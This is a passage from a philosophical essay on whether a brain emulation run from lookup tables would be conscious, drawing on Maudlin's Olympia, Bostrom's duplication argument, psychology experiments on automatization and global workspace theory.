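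In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) builds on Cao's work and rejects the idea of a perfect functional duplicate. He argues that two systems can only be more or less similar in what they do. If a chip takes a millisecond longer than the neuron it replaces, its function differs slightly, and perhaps the experience does too. Over billions of replacements, such differences add up. Chalmers has replied that neurons are noisy, so "a close approximation is as good as the real thing" if the neuron might have produced the chip's output anyway. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons' own activity keeps changing them, so comparing single operations doesn't show how the differences compound.

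This means that a functionalist has to say which differences matter, and nobody has settled that. He doesn't claim it shows that a computer couldn't reproduce everything that matters. *Is the mind a program?* defines *practical* functionalism as the claim that a coarse-grained simulation running at normal speed on a computer that fits on Earth would have the brain's experience. *Theoretical* functionalism is the claim that an arbitrarily detailed simulation would be conscious. Someone could accept theoretical functionalism and still think that Hall's engineers lost the em's experience when they first swapped simulated neurons for an algorithm. Godfrey-Smith suspects that large-scale electrical rhythms are essential. In fruit flies, for example, these rhythms synchronize with whichever flickering object the fly is attending to. Neuron tables that recorded only spikes might leave them out.

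Chalmers's own rule is that a description is fine-grained enough when it determines how the system is disposed to behave. But describing the em as one part with an immense number of states would do that too, and a table for a whole mind fits that description. Chalmers can't want this result, because Pelczar counts him among the functionalists who deny that such a table has a mind. His account of implementation excludes the table by requiring many separate parts, but then something other than behaviour has to determine how many. A functionalist can fairly say that there may be a right level of detail even if we don't know it, and that cautious engineers could keep more detail than they think they need, though the HashEms' owners have an incentive to keep less.

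### Where someone could stop

One could allow a table for each neuron but nothing larger. This fits Chalmers's original argument, but it makes the neuron's boundary very important, and if Cao is right, the unit that matters may sometimes be a single branch. Anyone who takes this view also has to explain why merging two tables would do harm if the full record of both cells is kept.

Stopping at the circuit is more natural for anyone who thinks that activity inside a small group of cells affects experience only through the signals the group sends out. The trimmed table for A, B and C would then be harmless. But Pelczar can say that the visual cortex is just a larger group that sends out signals, so anyone who stops at the circuit needs a reason to limit the group's size. Otherwise they must also accept Blocky, and then the replacement of other regions.

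Someone who accepts lookup tables for individual brain regions might still reject a single table for the whole brain, because they think the regions must at least affect one another. On that view, experience either ends abruptly when the last tables are merged or becomes indeterminate shortly before. Corbin also rejects a table for the whole brain, but for a different reason. In a 2008 message he considers a Game of Life board a trillion cells wide and a trillion high, and a table that takes the entire board to its next generation. He thinks that a brain run this way would "surely" not be conscious, even though it would skip no steps and every state would be correct. He scrambles the table's addresses so that no simple rule connects an entry's address with its contents. Corbin is therefore committed to saying that two machines can go through the same states in the same order and differ in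 experience, because of how each state leads to the next.

The last option is to limit time instead of size. A table could cover the whole brain as long as no lookup skipped more than one moment of experience. This view has to specify how long a moment is. Mogensen takes seriously the idea that experience comes in separate frames, with gaps that nobody would notice because nobody is there during them. If so, a table that skipped only the gaps would lose nothing. But then experience depends on the states and not on the processing that connects them. *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness* applies this idea to a mind simulated on a cellular automaton. If only the states matter, it is hard to see why loading each one from a disk would be worse than computing it, why the frames need loading at all when they are already on the disk, or why the disks couldn't be in different galaxies.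 Anyone who sets the limit at one moment has to accept all this or explain what computing a state adds to storing it.

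## Do people already replace thinking with remembered answers?

Hall had noticed that people's intuitions about whether a machine is conscious depend on how much its workings resemble their own, and that a lookup table strikes them as especially empty. His second post, published the day after his first, makes the table seem less alien by considering where its entries come from. HashLife fills its table as it runs, so if the pattern on the grid is a machine built from Life cells, the program gradually acquires a table for that machine's operations.

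Hall thinks something similar happens to people. Children learning to walk, tie their shoes, read or tell the time have to concentrate on details that adults no longer notice, which leaves adults free to think about something else. He even claims that nobody could have an authentically human experience without losing sight of lower-level details in this way. He leaves open how far the process can extend to higher levels.

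He also raises the obvious difficulty that HashLife needs an exact match, and nobody is ever in exactly the same situation twice. He answers that the brain contains circuits that look like *associative memory*, which finds the stored case nearest to the present one and can blend several if none is close enough. He first came across this idea in Pentti Kanerva's work.

### Finding the nearest memory

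Kanerva (1993), in *Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models*, describes a mathematical model of human long-term memory. The model uses strings of 1,000 bits to represent anything a person might perceive or think of. These strings serve as both addresses and contents. There are 2<sup>1000</sup> possible addresses, too many for each to have its own storage location, so the model has only a million locations, with addresses chosen at random.

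An incoming string will practically never match any of these addresses, so the memory activates every location whose address differs from the string in at most 447 of its 1,000 bits. Two random strings differ in about 500 bits, and on average about 445 locations are close enough to be activated.

Each location has 1,000 counters, one per bit. To store a string, the memory updates the counters at every active location, adding 1 where the string has a 1 and subtracting 1 where it has a 0. Each new string is added to the counts left by earlier ones. To recall a string, the memory activates the locations near the cue and adds up their counters for each bit, returning a 1 if the total is above zero and a 0 otherwise.

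The right string can still be recovered from this mixture. Suppose the memory holds 10,000 random strings and the cue is the exact address of one of them. All 445 active locations contain a copy of that string, which moves each total by 445 in the right direction. Each of the other strings has, on average, only about 0.2 copies in the active locations. Together they add about 2,000 stray votes to each total, which mostly cancel out. Kanerva's formula gives each total a standard deviation of about 53, so a bit comes out wrong only if the stray votes push its total more than eight standard deviations in the wrong direction. A slightly inaccurate cue activates most of the same locations and usually retrieves the same string.

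In one demonstration, Kanerva stored nine pictures of a circle, each 256 bits with 20% noise. A tenth noisy circle retrieved a much cleaner one, and that one retrieved a nearly perfect one, although no clean circle had been stored. In another demonstration, the picture of each Roman numeral from I to V served as the address for the next. A noisy III retrieved IV, then V, then VI, and the picture became cleaner at each step. Kanerva compares this to hearing a few notes from the middle of a tune and remembering the rest. Like Hall's table for a whole mind, this memory uses each result as part of the next key, but in this memory small errors shrink instead of building up.

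An ordinary computer memory is the special case of Kanerva's model in which every possible address has a location and only an exact match counts. A lookup in Kanerva's memory takes far more work, because it compares the cue with a million addresses each time. This is quick only if the comparisons happen in parallel, as he thinks they could in the brain. If human memory works at all like this, remembering an answer replaces a long series of steps with a single step that involves a very large number of parts at once. A causal-organisation functionalist could find that much more acceptable than reading a line from a list.

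### From counting to remembering

Kanerva's model shows how a brain could retrieve the nearest case, but it takes experiments to show whether practice turns thinking into remembering. In *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (1988), the psychologist Gordon Logan proposed that it does. In his *instance theory*, a beginner works out each answer by some general method, and every attempt leaves a memory trace, or instance. When the same problem comes up again, its traces race each other and the general method, and the first to finish supplies the answer. Logan calls performance automatic when the answer comes from memory. The method never gets faster, but more traces make it more likely that one will be quick. In Logan's simulations, the method won only 21% of races by the sixteenth presentation of a problem.

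To test the theory, Logan used sums that adults have never memorised. In *alphabet arithmetic*, A + 2 = C is true because C is two letters after A. People judged such equations true or false. Each person practised with ten letters and the numbers 2 to 5, in true and false versions, which made 80 problems. They saw each one 72 times over twelve sessions.

At first people count through the alphabet, and each extra letter typically adds 400 to 500 milliseconds. If they remember the answer instead, the number of letters should make no difference to the time. By the twelfth session the time per letter was close to zero. When people switched to unpractised letters in a thirteenth session, the time per letter rose back to about 400 milliseconds. They had learned particular answers and hadn't become much better at counting through the alphabet.

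Logan's theory also predicts how quickly people improve. The time to answer a problem should follow a *power law*, *a* + *bN*<sup>−*c*</sup>, where *N* is the number of times the person has seen it, *a* is the fastest possible time, *b* is the most time practice can save and *c* is the rate of learning. For true problems with the number 2, the best fit was 384 + 2,052*N*<sup>−0.317</sup> milliseconds. This formula gives about 2.4 seconds for the first presentation, 1.4 for the tenth and 0.9 for the last.

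Problems with the number 5 didn't fit so well. After about 24 presentations, people suddenly began to improve faster, and several said they had deliberately memorised these problems because they were the hardest. Logan did the same when he tried the task, using his initials to remember G + 5 = L.

### One method at a time

Rickard (1997), in *Bending the Power Law*, agrees that people move from calculating to remembering with practice, but denies that both processes run at once and the faster one supplies the answer. On his account, a person can complete only one retrieval at a time, so on any given attempt they must either calculate or remember. He also thinks practice strengthens a single record for each problem instead of adding separate traces, which is closer to how HashLife stores each case.

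Rickard gave people an invented operation. To solve 4 # 17, they subtracted 4 from 17, added 1 and added the result to 17, which gives 31. They practised twelve such problems 90 times each, and on a third of these attempts they reported whether they had calculated or remembered the answer. By about the sixtieth round they were remembering nearly every answer. For 41% of the problems, people switched in a single step, reporting that they calculated up to some point and never again after it.

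The power law failed for the times as a whole but held separately for calculated and remembered answers, as Rickard had predicted. This is good evidence against a simple race, although his model had nine adjustable numbers while Logan's had five, and he relied on people's reports to sort the answers. One participant, who reported calculating almost throughout, showed no such departure from the power law. He was one of the fastest at the start and slower than everyone else by the end.

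The learning was also surprisingly narrow. Practising 4 # 17 = 31 gave people little or no help with filling the gap in 4 # __ = 31. They made errors on 2.4% of practised problems, 25% of reversed ones and 28.4% of completely new ones. Remembered answers seem to have the same weakness as the entries in the table for Aunt Bertha, where changing one answer about her husband leaves the others unchanged.

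Rickard's model also suits Hall's argument because it treats even the original calculation as a series of retrievals, since an adult doing 17 − 4 remembers that the answer is 13. Practice then replaces several small lookups with one larger lookup, much as HashLife moves from small blocks to bigger ones.

### Do people just count faster?

Some psychologists doubt that people ever stop calculating. In *Scrutinizing Patterns of Solution Times in Alphabet-arithmetic Tasks*, Thevenot, Dewi and colleagues point out that the deliberately memorised problems distort the results. If people quickly recall the answers for the largest number but still count for all the others, the average time per letter falls. The researchers re-examined Logan and Klapp's 1991 figures for eight people, then trained nineteen people for 25 sessions instead of twelve.

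| Milliseconds per letter | Session 1 | Session 12 | Session 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logan and Klapp, all problems | 486 | 45 | – |
| Logan and Klapp, without the number 5 | – | about 125 | – |
| Thevenot and colleagues, all problems | 472 | 163 | 108 |
| Thevenot and colleagues, without the number 5 | 536 | 286 | 217 |

People can recite the alphabet in their heads at about 115 milliseconds per letter, so 45 milliseconds per letter is too fast for counting, but 125 and 217 are slow enough. Six of the nineteen participants never showed the sudden improvement on the hardest problems, and still took 265 milliseconds per letter after 25 sessions. When Thevenot and colleagues ran a second experiment with numbers up to 6, the improvement moved from problems with 5 to problems with 6, as expected if people memorise the problems that are most tedious to count.

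People evidently differ. Dewi Freitag's later thesis, *To Count or Not To Count, That's the Question* (2022), identified three main groups of learners with different strategies. The same dispute continues over ordinary addition. Chen and Campbell (2018) concluded that there was no reason to give up the retrieval theory, and Thevenot and Barrouillet replied in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory* (2020) that Chen and Campbell had left out problems that mattered. Fast counting explains Rickard's results less convincingly, since people who had only become quicker at his three-step sums should also have done well on new ones.

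Practice replaces some thinking with remembered answers, though less uniformly than Hall suggests. His examples are mostly physical skills, for which there is less evidence of this kind. Researchers have extended instance theory to typing, reaching and walking, and the paper *Motor control for instance* describes the results as quite successful.

### What drops out of awareness?

Hall's argument also works only if the skipped steps leave consciousness. Logan admits that the evidence for this is mainly that people can't easily introspect on what they do automatically. He suggests that someone who counts from E to J can notice each letter on the way, whereas retrieval is a single step with nothing in between. But people may also fail to notice steps that do take place. Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016), in *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, argue that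 adults' counting in small additions can be so fast that it is mistaken for retrieval. So an answer that seems to have just come to mind may still have been produced step by step.

Forgetting also makes it hard to tell whether people are conscious of their practised actions. Drivers sometimes pull away from a traffic light, change gear and then realise that they remember none of it. They may have been dimly aware of the gear change but be unable to recall it. On Logan's theory, the ten-thousandth occasion leaves a memory trace just as the tenth did, but the trace is hard to pick out among so many similar ones.

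Knowing that problems repeat doesn't seem to have much effect on how quickly people learn to answer them automatically. *The role of awareness of repetition during the development of automaticity* compared an "aware" group with a control group in a dot-counting experiment. Both groups took an average of 7.25 blocks of practice to get down to 100 milliseconds per dot, which the study counted as automatic. This result is about awareness of the repetition and doesn't show what people experienced while they answered.

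Brain scans don't settle the question either. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* compared children, adolescents and adults doing very small additions. With age, activity in a region of the parietal lobe depended more strongly on the size of the sum. According to the paper, this suggests that adults still use a procedure, but automatically. Supporters of retrieval can reply that larger sums are also harder to remember, because people meet them less often and confuse them with one another. Such scans also show only which regions respond to a sum, not whether the person is aware of each step.

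### How high up can it go?

Both accounts of practice give Hall some support. If Logan or Rickard is right, a conscious person already gets many answers by lookup, so giving an em a lookup table for multiplication would introduce little that was foreign to it. If people instead count quickly without noticing, some mental steps happen without being experienced as steps. Replacing those steps with a table might remove nothing the em was ever aware of.

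The comparison also counts against his view. Someone who has memorised E + 5 = J no longer goes through F, G, H and I in their head, and remembering the answer doesn't bring back the experience of doing so. They are still aware of the J, but presumably because the rest of their mind uses it. If practice is a guide to what tables do, it suggests that an em would stop experiencing whatever the table had taken over and would go on experiencing the rest.

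For a table that covers part of a mind, that may be acceptable. Logan's example is a driver who is deep in conversation with a visiting scholar and arrives at the office instead of the restaurant. The driving has become automatic, but the driver is busy with the conversation. Hall himself says that people lose the lower-level details as they become concerned with higher-level ones. A table for a whole mind would also cover the conversation and whatever else the driver might have thought about, leaving no higher level to be concerned with. Evidence about practised skills can't show that experience would survive such a table, because in every case the practised person is still attending to something outside the skill.

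Hall could reply that no particular level looks like the last one an em could safely hand over. That is the earlier puzzle about where experience stops, and practice doesn't solve it. People never come close to handing over the top level, because new situations keep arising. In *Ability to Consolidate Instances as a Proxy for the Association*, children became steadily faster over twenty repetitions of a task, then slowed substantially when given new items. An em whose owner kept its days as predictable as possible could hand over much more than any human has, and nobody has studied a person in that position.

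## Does an experience have to be computed again each time?

An em whose days hardly varied would get most of its answers from the lookup table, so it matters how the table was filled. Engineers could fill a row by running the em on an input and storing the result, as the owners of HashEms do. They could record what a biological person did in the same situation, though this works only for situations someone has been in. Or they could predict the result with a model that needs less computation, such as the neural networks that Hall's engineers train on recordings from real brains.

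If emulations are conscious, running the em to fill a row of the lookup table produces the experience before anyone consults the table. A recording also starts from an experience somebody had. It is harder to judge whether predicting a response produces an experience. Ben can predict that Ada will say "good morning" without feeling what she feels. But a model that predicted her every word and hesitation, on any subject, might have to reproduce so much of her mind that running it would amount to running Ada.

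Filling a complete table by running the em would be monstrous. In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, Yudkowsky points out that it would create an unimaginable number of people, some of them in extreme pain. Most would go mad, because nearly all possible streams of sensory input are noise unrelated to what the person does.

### Where the table's words come from

Yudkowsky's main argument starts from the fact that almost every possible table produces gibberish, so one that produces sensible descriptions of its inner life needs an explanation. If engineers computed the table from a description of a brain, the explanation is the conscious process they ran. Yudkowsky compares the table to a mobile phone, which produces talk about consciousness because a conscious person is speaking at the other end. If engineers instead generated vast numbers of random tables and picked one that behaved like a person, whatever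 recognised the right table was probably conscious, and the comparison still holds. If a philosopher stipulates that the right table came up by luck, its words come from the philosopher imagining them.

This explains why the table's outputs mention consciousness, but it doesn't show that the table is conscious when someone uses it. The phone comparison hides this difference, because the speaker is on the line at the time. A letter is a closer comparison. If your grandmother wrote that her knee hurt, she wrote it because of a real pain, but rereading the letter doesn't cause any new pain. Similarly, an emulation once had the experiences described in a computed table, but it may have stopped running years ago.

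Yudkowsky agrees that the consciousness isn't in the table, and thinks that a table generated by pure chance wouldn't be conscious. Such a table could match a computed one in every row, and the two would then work the same way. Anyone who thinks that only the computed table has experiences when it is used must therefore hold that present experience depends on how a machine was made.

### One good morning or a million?

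Suppose an employer starts a million pairs of ems from the same saved files of Ada and Ben and gives every pair identical inputs. The computer simulates the first pair's greeting and looks up the result for the others. Has Ada's experience of the greeting occurred once or a million times?

Programmers face a similar question when they cache a function. If a function returns 120 and also rings a bell, a cached version returns 120 every time but rings the bell only the first time. Programmers call the bell a side effect, and they avoid caching functions whose side effects matter. Caching the greeting would lose nearly all of the experience if experience is a side effect like the bell, but would be harmless if experience is like the returned number.

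Even without caching, a million identical simulations might not produce a million experiences. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) distinguishes two views. Under *Duplication*, two brains in identical states produce two experiences that feel exactly alike, while under *Unification* they produce only one. Bostrom treats the number of persons as a separate question, since someone might hold that one person could have the same experience twice at once.

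He defends Duplication partly on ethical grounds. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so suffering would be no reason to object to the copying. He also thinks the universe is probably infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain almost certainly occurs somewhere, whatever we do. Unification would then imply something worse, that nobody could ever cause a new pain.

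Bostrom also argues that Unification would undermine scientific evidence. Suppose the universe is infinite and the temperature of its background radiation is 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. Somewhere, faulty instruments will give observers a reading of 3.1, but far more observers will read 2.7, which is why our reading of 2.7 is good evidence. If each possible experience occurred only once, however many brains had it, correct readings would be no more common than mistaken ones.

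Unification also implies, oddly, that your brain might begin to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first enters a state no other brain has been in, and stop two minutes later.

The philosopher Arnold Zuboff was the only explicit defender of Unification that Bostrom found. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving the same signals. Surgeons swap one small part at a time until all the matter has changed places. If you began as one of these brains, you would end up on the other side without having crossed the table at any moment. Zuboff concludes that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there were two identical streams of experience throughout, whichever brain we say is which. On a mailing list, Bruno Marchal called Bostrom's own argument from infinity "wishful thinking" and argued that ethics would survive even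 if every experience occurred, because some histories would still be common and others rare.

If Unification is true, the employer's caching removes no experience, because the other 999,999 simulations would have added none. If Duplication is true, caching removes experiences only if a lookup doesn't produce one. In that case, it reduces a million experiences to one, which would be bad if the greeting is pleasant but good if it is painful. A city with a huge population might then contain far less happiness than Hanson's way of counting suggests.

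*Which Computations Do I Care About?* proposes that the minds of two versions of your brain deserve equal moral weight if you couldn't tell from the inside which version you were. This test seems to favour counting the lookups, because if Ada's greeting came from the table, she can't tell afterwards that it did. But the test compares two minds, and during the lookup there may be no mind that could try to tell.

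### Fractions of an experience

Bostrom explores what makes one mind into two by imagining a conscious computer whose copper wires are all split lengthwise. Drawing an imaginary plane through the wires changes nothing, but inserting insulation along that plane creates two computers, because each half could then behave differently if its inputs differed. Moving the halves apart afterwards only changes where they are. By this test, a million computers that each simulated the greeting would have a million experiences, even if they all happened to do the same thing.

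He also considers machines in which only some circuits are duplicated. A duplicated part has its own experience only if it would have had one running by itself. As a rough rule, then, when the computer mostly looks up a greeting, the parts it recomputes add experience only if they are large enough, and last long enough, to have supported some experience alone.

Bostrom also considers computers with unreliable parts. If each logic gate gives the right output 99% of the time, a run with 1,000 gate operations will go perfectly about once in 23,000 attempts. He looks only at the perfect runs, on a series of machines that range from fully reliable to completely random. The fully reliable machine has the experience, while the completely random one only passes through the same states by chance. Since no sharp line divides the series, he concludes that the quantity of experience declines gradually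 while its felt quality stays the same. A machine might have 0.85 of a painful experience, which would be less pain than a whole one in the same sense that there is less pain when one person suffers than when two do.

This allows another reply to Chalmers's fading argument. Joe's experience of the red uniforms could shrink in quantity as chips replace his neurons while the red stayed just as bright, so he would have no change to notice. Someone who doubts that tables are conscious could say the same of an em. As its tables grew, its experience might shrink to nothing without ever feeling fainter.

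### Olympia

Bostrom assumes that what a machine would have done affects how much experience it has. In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) argued that this assumption leads to a contradiction for anyone who thinks that consciousness is computation. Such a person holds that running the right program on the right data is enough for, say, a toothache, and that a machine can have a toothache only if it performs a nontrivial computation. Maudlin adds that an experience depends only on the physical activity at the time, so an object that does nothing and affects nothing can't create or remove the experience. He designs a machine that runs the program with as little physical activity as possible, and uses it to show that the three claims conflict.

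1. Start with Klara, a machine that has a toothache when it runs a certain program on a certain tape. Klara can be made of anything, and Maudlin pictures clockwork. The tape is a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for 1 and an empty trough for 0.
2. Note which trough Klara visits at each step of the toothache run, and put the troughs in that order. If Klara visits a trough more than once, place a twin at each later position and connect them all with pipes, so that they fill and empty together.
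3. Build an arm that sweeps along the row once, filling or emptying each trough as Klara would have done. The arm makes the right changes in the right order, but it would do the same whatever the troughs contained, so it performs no computation worth the name.
4. Attach a float at each trough, and run a chain from it to a spare copy of Klara. A block of wood jams the copy's gears in the state that Klara would have reached at that step. If the arm arrives and the water level is wrong, the float moves and the chain pulls out the block. That copy takes over and the arm stops.

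Maudlin calls the whole machine Olympia. With any tape, it does what Klara would have done, so it is running Klara's program. With the toothache tape, no float moves and every spare copy stays still. If running the program is enough, Olympia has a toothache. Taking away the spare copies leaves the activity exactly the same, but now there is only the arm, which computes nothing, so there is no toothache.

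A believer in computation might say that the activity does differ, because the two machines would have behaved differently with another tape. Maudlin answers with a pinball machine. Removing pins that the ball never comes near changes where it would have gone after a different launch, but not what happens on this one. He also describes smaller changes to Olympia. A thin piece of metal could hang between the motionless gears of each spare copy, without touching them, so that the gears would jam if they ever started. Or the chains might slowly rust until they would snap if pulled. On the believer's view, the toothache would then have to vanish once the chains had rusted too far, although the moving parts had not changed.

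Maudlin concludes that running a program is not enough for experience, and that the parts of a system must also affect one another in the right way. This still allows for conscious machines made of silicon or even water pipes. But it counts against HashEms, because a HashEm that finds every case in its table resembles Olympia. It uses only stored results, and the full emulator, which is there for cases missing from the table, never runs. If Maudlin is right, the idle emulator then contributes nothing to the em's experience.

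### Ways to resist Maudlin

One response is to accept that idle parts matter. In the mailing-list thread on implementation, Christopher Maloney argued that the inactive copies are part of the physical structure and help determine which program it runs. But Marchal had asked how a conscious experience in a single run could need a block that did nothing in that run, and it is hard to see a good answer.

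The philosopher Eric Barnes instead denies that Olympia is computing. In *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991), he argues that in a genuine computation the input must be an active cause of what the machine does. Olympia's toothache run fails this condition, because the water in the troughs doesn't make the arm do anything. Hall's lookup table meets it, because the question determines which row the machine reads.

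Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, proposes a different account of what it takes to run a program. Maudlin's problem arises because consciousness seems to depend on activity, while computation seems to depend on structure. Klein makes computation depend on activity too, by tying it to changes in the intrinsic properties of the working material, so extra machinery makes no difference. Bostrom illustrates an earlier version of the idea with faulty components. If none of them fails, the machine has run the program. If some fail but give the right output by luck, the machine has only imitated a run, because the failed parts weren't exercising the abilities that the program requires. A table exercises a different ability, that of returning a stored entry, so Klein's account could rescue computational theories of consciousness without implying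 that a table runs the original program.

*Olympia and Other O-Machines* (2015) grants that Olympia computes, but classes it with Turing's "O-machines" rather than with ordinary computers. An O-machine can consult an oracle that supplies answers in a single step. According to the paper, a machine that reproduces a series of changes fixed in advance belongs in this class, even if it would have behaved like an ordinary computer given other data, because its basic operations, the places where someone could intervene, are different. This account fits lookup tables well, since an engineer can change only whole entries.

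Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, thinks Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing a function with the actual computations. A computational theory can therefore still require a certain kind of process, and the lookup table would have to qualify as that kind of process.

### Playing a brain back

In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) imagine recording the electrical pulses of every neuron in a biological brain during a conscious experience, then playing them back into the same neurons. If the pulses cause experience, the playback should recreate it. But the equipment makes each neuron fire during playback, so the firing would stay the same even if the neurons were disconnected and scattered. This leads to the absurd conclusion that disconnected, scattered neurons might have an experience together.

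*How much can we change the causality of the brain and keep consciousness?* (2022) disputes the claim that this challenges the major theories of consciousness. If a theory requires neurons to influence one another, the playback can indeed fail to meet that requirement even though the neurons fire in the right pattern. Maudlin had made a similar point about an earlier story by Zuboff, in which surgeons cut the connections between neurons and cartridges then fire each neuron at the right time. Before the surgery, neuron B wouldn't have fired if neuron A hadn't. Afterwards it would have fired anyway, so the scattered brain no longer runs the same program.

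*Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), by the same researchers, describes a later version that is harder to dismiss. They simulated a tiny visual system with two input nodes and five cortical neurons. Green light switched on both nodes and made all five neurons fire, while red or blue light switched on only one node and made only one neuron fire. The researchers recorded the neurons' voltages under green light, then connected each neuron to a simulated voltage clamp, a device that measures a neuron's voltage and injects current whenever it departs from a set value.

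With the clamp set to the green recording, all five neurons fired even under red light, because the clamp supplied the missing input. Under green light, the clamp had nothing to correct and injected no current. The neurons affected one another just as they would have without it, but they could not have responded differently to another colour. If consciousness depends on the full computation, switching on the clamp would change or remove consciousness even when the clamp injected no current.

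Klein's approach suggests the reply that the experience of green continues, because the clamped neurons keep their own ability to respond to red even though the clamp would override it. A vase packed in foam is likewise still fragile, although it won't break if someone drops it. This reply doesn't apply to the lookup table, which has no neurons whose abilities could survive.

The cases differ in two ways that people often run together:

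| Case | Would it give the right outputs for other inputs? | Do the mind's parts affect one another during the run? |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron-by-neuron emulation | Yes | Yes |
| Playback into disconnected neurons | No | No |
| Clamp that never has to act | No | Yes |
| Olympia with the toothache tape | Yes | No |
| Complete lookup table | Yes | No, or only from one step to the next |

Someone who rejects recordings only because they would give wrong answers to other questions has no reason to reject the table, which would answer those correctly. But if the objection is that nothing in a recording does any thinking, it should apply to the table as well. The unused clamp helps to separate these reasons. Most people would probably say that the clamped brain still sees green. If so, experience depends on the actual influences, and the missing alternatives make no difference. That judgement favours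 Maudlin and counts against the table, because the table's main advantage over a recording is that it covers the alternatives.

### Does anything need to run at all?

Marchal draws the opposite conclusion from Olympia, keeping the view that consciousness is computation and giving up the claim that it depends on physical activity. On his view, experience belongs to computations as mathematical objects, whether or not any machine carries them out.

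Moravec reaches a similar view by asking what it means for a machine to contain a simulation. A computer simulating the weather contains only numbers until another program translates them into pictures of clouds. Moravec sees no principled limit on how complicated this translation can be, since one that is impractical today might be easy later. Mathematically, a huge lookup table can do the translation by listing a picture for every state of the machine. But such a table can turn any process into any series of pictures. A ticking clock simulates a whole world if a playbook lists what happens at each tick. Even the clock is unnecessary, since someone could read the playbook at any pace.

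Moravec accepts this result, though most people would take it as proof that something has gone wrong. He adopts Platonism, the view that mathematical objects exist whether or not anyone writes them down. On this view, simulated worlds are among those objects, and so is ours, which seems more real only because we are in it. Computers, books and brains are different ways of looking at minds that exist anyway. The difference between a recording and an interactive program also stops being important. Moravec compares the program to old teaching books that sent readers to page 56 if they answered A and page 79 if they answered B. He regards even a human being as a compact way of encoding such a script.

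In Egan's novel *Permutation City*, after the experiment with scrambled moments, one character concludes that a mind's states don't need to occur in order, in one place or on one computer. He thinks its pattern can exist in events scattered like dust across space and time. He therefore runs only the beginning of the city's world and switches the computers off, and in the novel the inhabitants carry on. A causal-organisation functionalist would reject his initial conclusion, because the scattered events don't cause one another.

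In *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?*, Regehr approaches the question through ordinary programming. Beings inside a simulation can't feel a compiler's optimisations, and it seems they can't feel HashLife skipping steps either. But suppose the programmers can prove that a simulated universe will wind down to a certain final state. They could then replace the first state with the last, which seems to differ from HashLife only in degree. Another technique, Time Warp, lets some processors run ahead and undoes their work if a late message contradicts it, so a simulated person might suffer the same injury twice, or be dead for a while before the computer undid the death. Regehr suspects a mistake somewhere and lists six possibilities, which have different consequences for Hall's table.

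| Regehr's possibility | What would follow for the table |
|---|---|
| The idea of self-awareness is confused | The question whether the table is conscious may have no answer |
| Minds depend on quantum effects that we can't simulate | The original emulation already lacked a mind |
| God gives out souls | No fact about programming could settle the matter |
| Compilers should treat self-awareness as a side effect and preserve it | Caching can destroy experience even when every output is right |
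| The effects of caching are too small to matter to a mind | Small tables are harmless, but this doesn't cover a table for a whole mind |
| Every system that mathematics can describe already exists | Neither the emulation nor the table creates any experience |

Regehr prefers the last one, partly because it removes the need to explain why our universe's equations are special. One reader suggested a more modest rule, that a life counts as simulated if someone could retrieve what happened in it. HashLife would usually pass, since a program can recover the steps it skipped, but a jump straight to the final state would fail. Regehr doubted that being observed makes a simulation real. Another problem with the rule is that a diary lets people retrieve what happened without making it happen again.

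Platonism implies that everything contains every mind. With the right playbook, the jostling atoms in a rock are the thoughts of a self-aware being, and Moravec accepts this. An obvious objection is that the thoughts come from the playbook rather than the rock. To read a day of Ada's life from a clock, you would need a list of 864,000 states, and someone would have to work out Ada's day to write it. Moravec seems to concede this when he draws a comparison with a library of all possible books, where finding a particular book takes as much effort as writing it. But he thinks the effort matters only to outsiders, since the minds in the rock make sense to themselves.

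He also accepts most of the moral consequences. If suffering exists in its own mathematical world whatever anyone does, people who run a simulation full of agony are only looking at it, and needn't be worse than novelists who write unhappy characters. Moravec still thinks cruelty to people in the street is more serious because its effects on our own future are harder to undo, though he doesn't consider the victims more real.

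On this view the table for Em City is as conscious as the emulation it replaced, but so is an empty server rack, and the employer who caches a million greetings deprives nobody of anything. One of Regehr's readers objected that this doesn't answer the original question. If he punches you and asks whether it hurt, he is asking about that punch, and the existence of every possible painful punch somewhere doesn't tell him whether that one hurt.

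## What do scientific theories of consciousness say about a mind run from a table?

In one common experiment, a screen shows an arrow for an instant and then a second arrow that masks it. If the second follows quickly enough, people say they never saw the first, yet they react faster to the second when both point the same way. Their brains registered the first arrow, but they didn't experience it. Most scientific theories of consciousness try to explain what else has to happen for someone to see the first arrow.

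Researchers built these theories to explain people, so anyone who applies one to an em has to decide how much of it is about brains and how much is about minds in general. Two of the tables already described make useful test cases. One replaces only Blocky's visual cortex, and the other is Hall's table for a whole mind.

### Broadcasting and self-monitoring

*Global workspace theory* compares the mind to a theatre. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) describes specialised processes for vision, hearing, memory, language and movement working in parallel in the dark. They compete to put something on a small lit stage, the workspace, and whatever wins is broadcast to all of them. On this theory, the masked arrow influenced the hand but never reached the stage.

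Blocky's table replaces one specialist. Its signals compete for the workspace as the natural ones did, and the winners still reach memory and speech, so the theory gives no reason to think he is blind. A table that replaced the workspace itself would be harder to judge. Its key would combine everything the specialists submit with the workspace's current contents, and its entry would specify the winner. The winner would still be broadcast to every specialist, but no competition would take place.

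Hall's table has no specialists, so it has nothing to broadcast to. A defender could reply that a workspace is defined by what it achieves. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, notes that on a purely functional reading even a giant lookup table could implement a workspace. She adds that nobody has yet developed a principled way to tell which behaviours would show that it did.

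One candidate for behavioural evidence of a workspace is the attentional blink. People who watch a rapid stream of pictures often miss a second target that comes soon after a first. Workspace theorists explain this by saying that the first target is still occupying the workspace. Hall's table would miss the second target too. But engineers could build a system with no workspace and program it to miss the same targets. If the rest of its behaviour also matched the em's, the two would have identical tables, so no behaviour could show that the table had a workspace.

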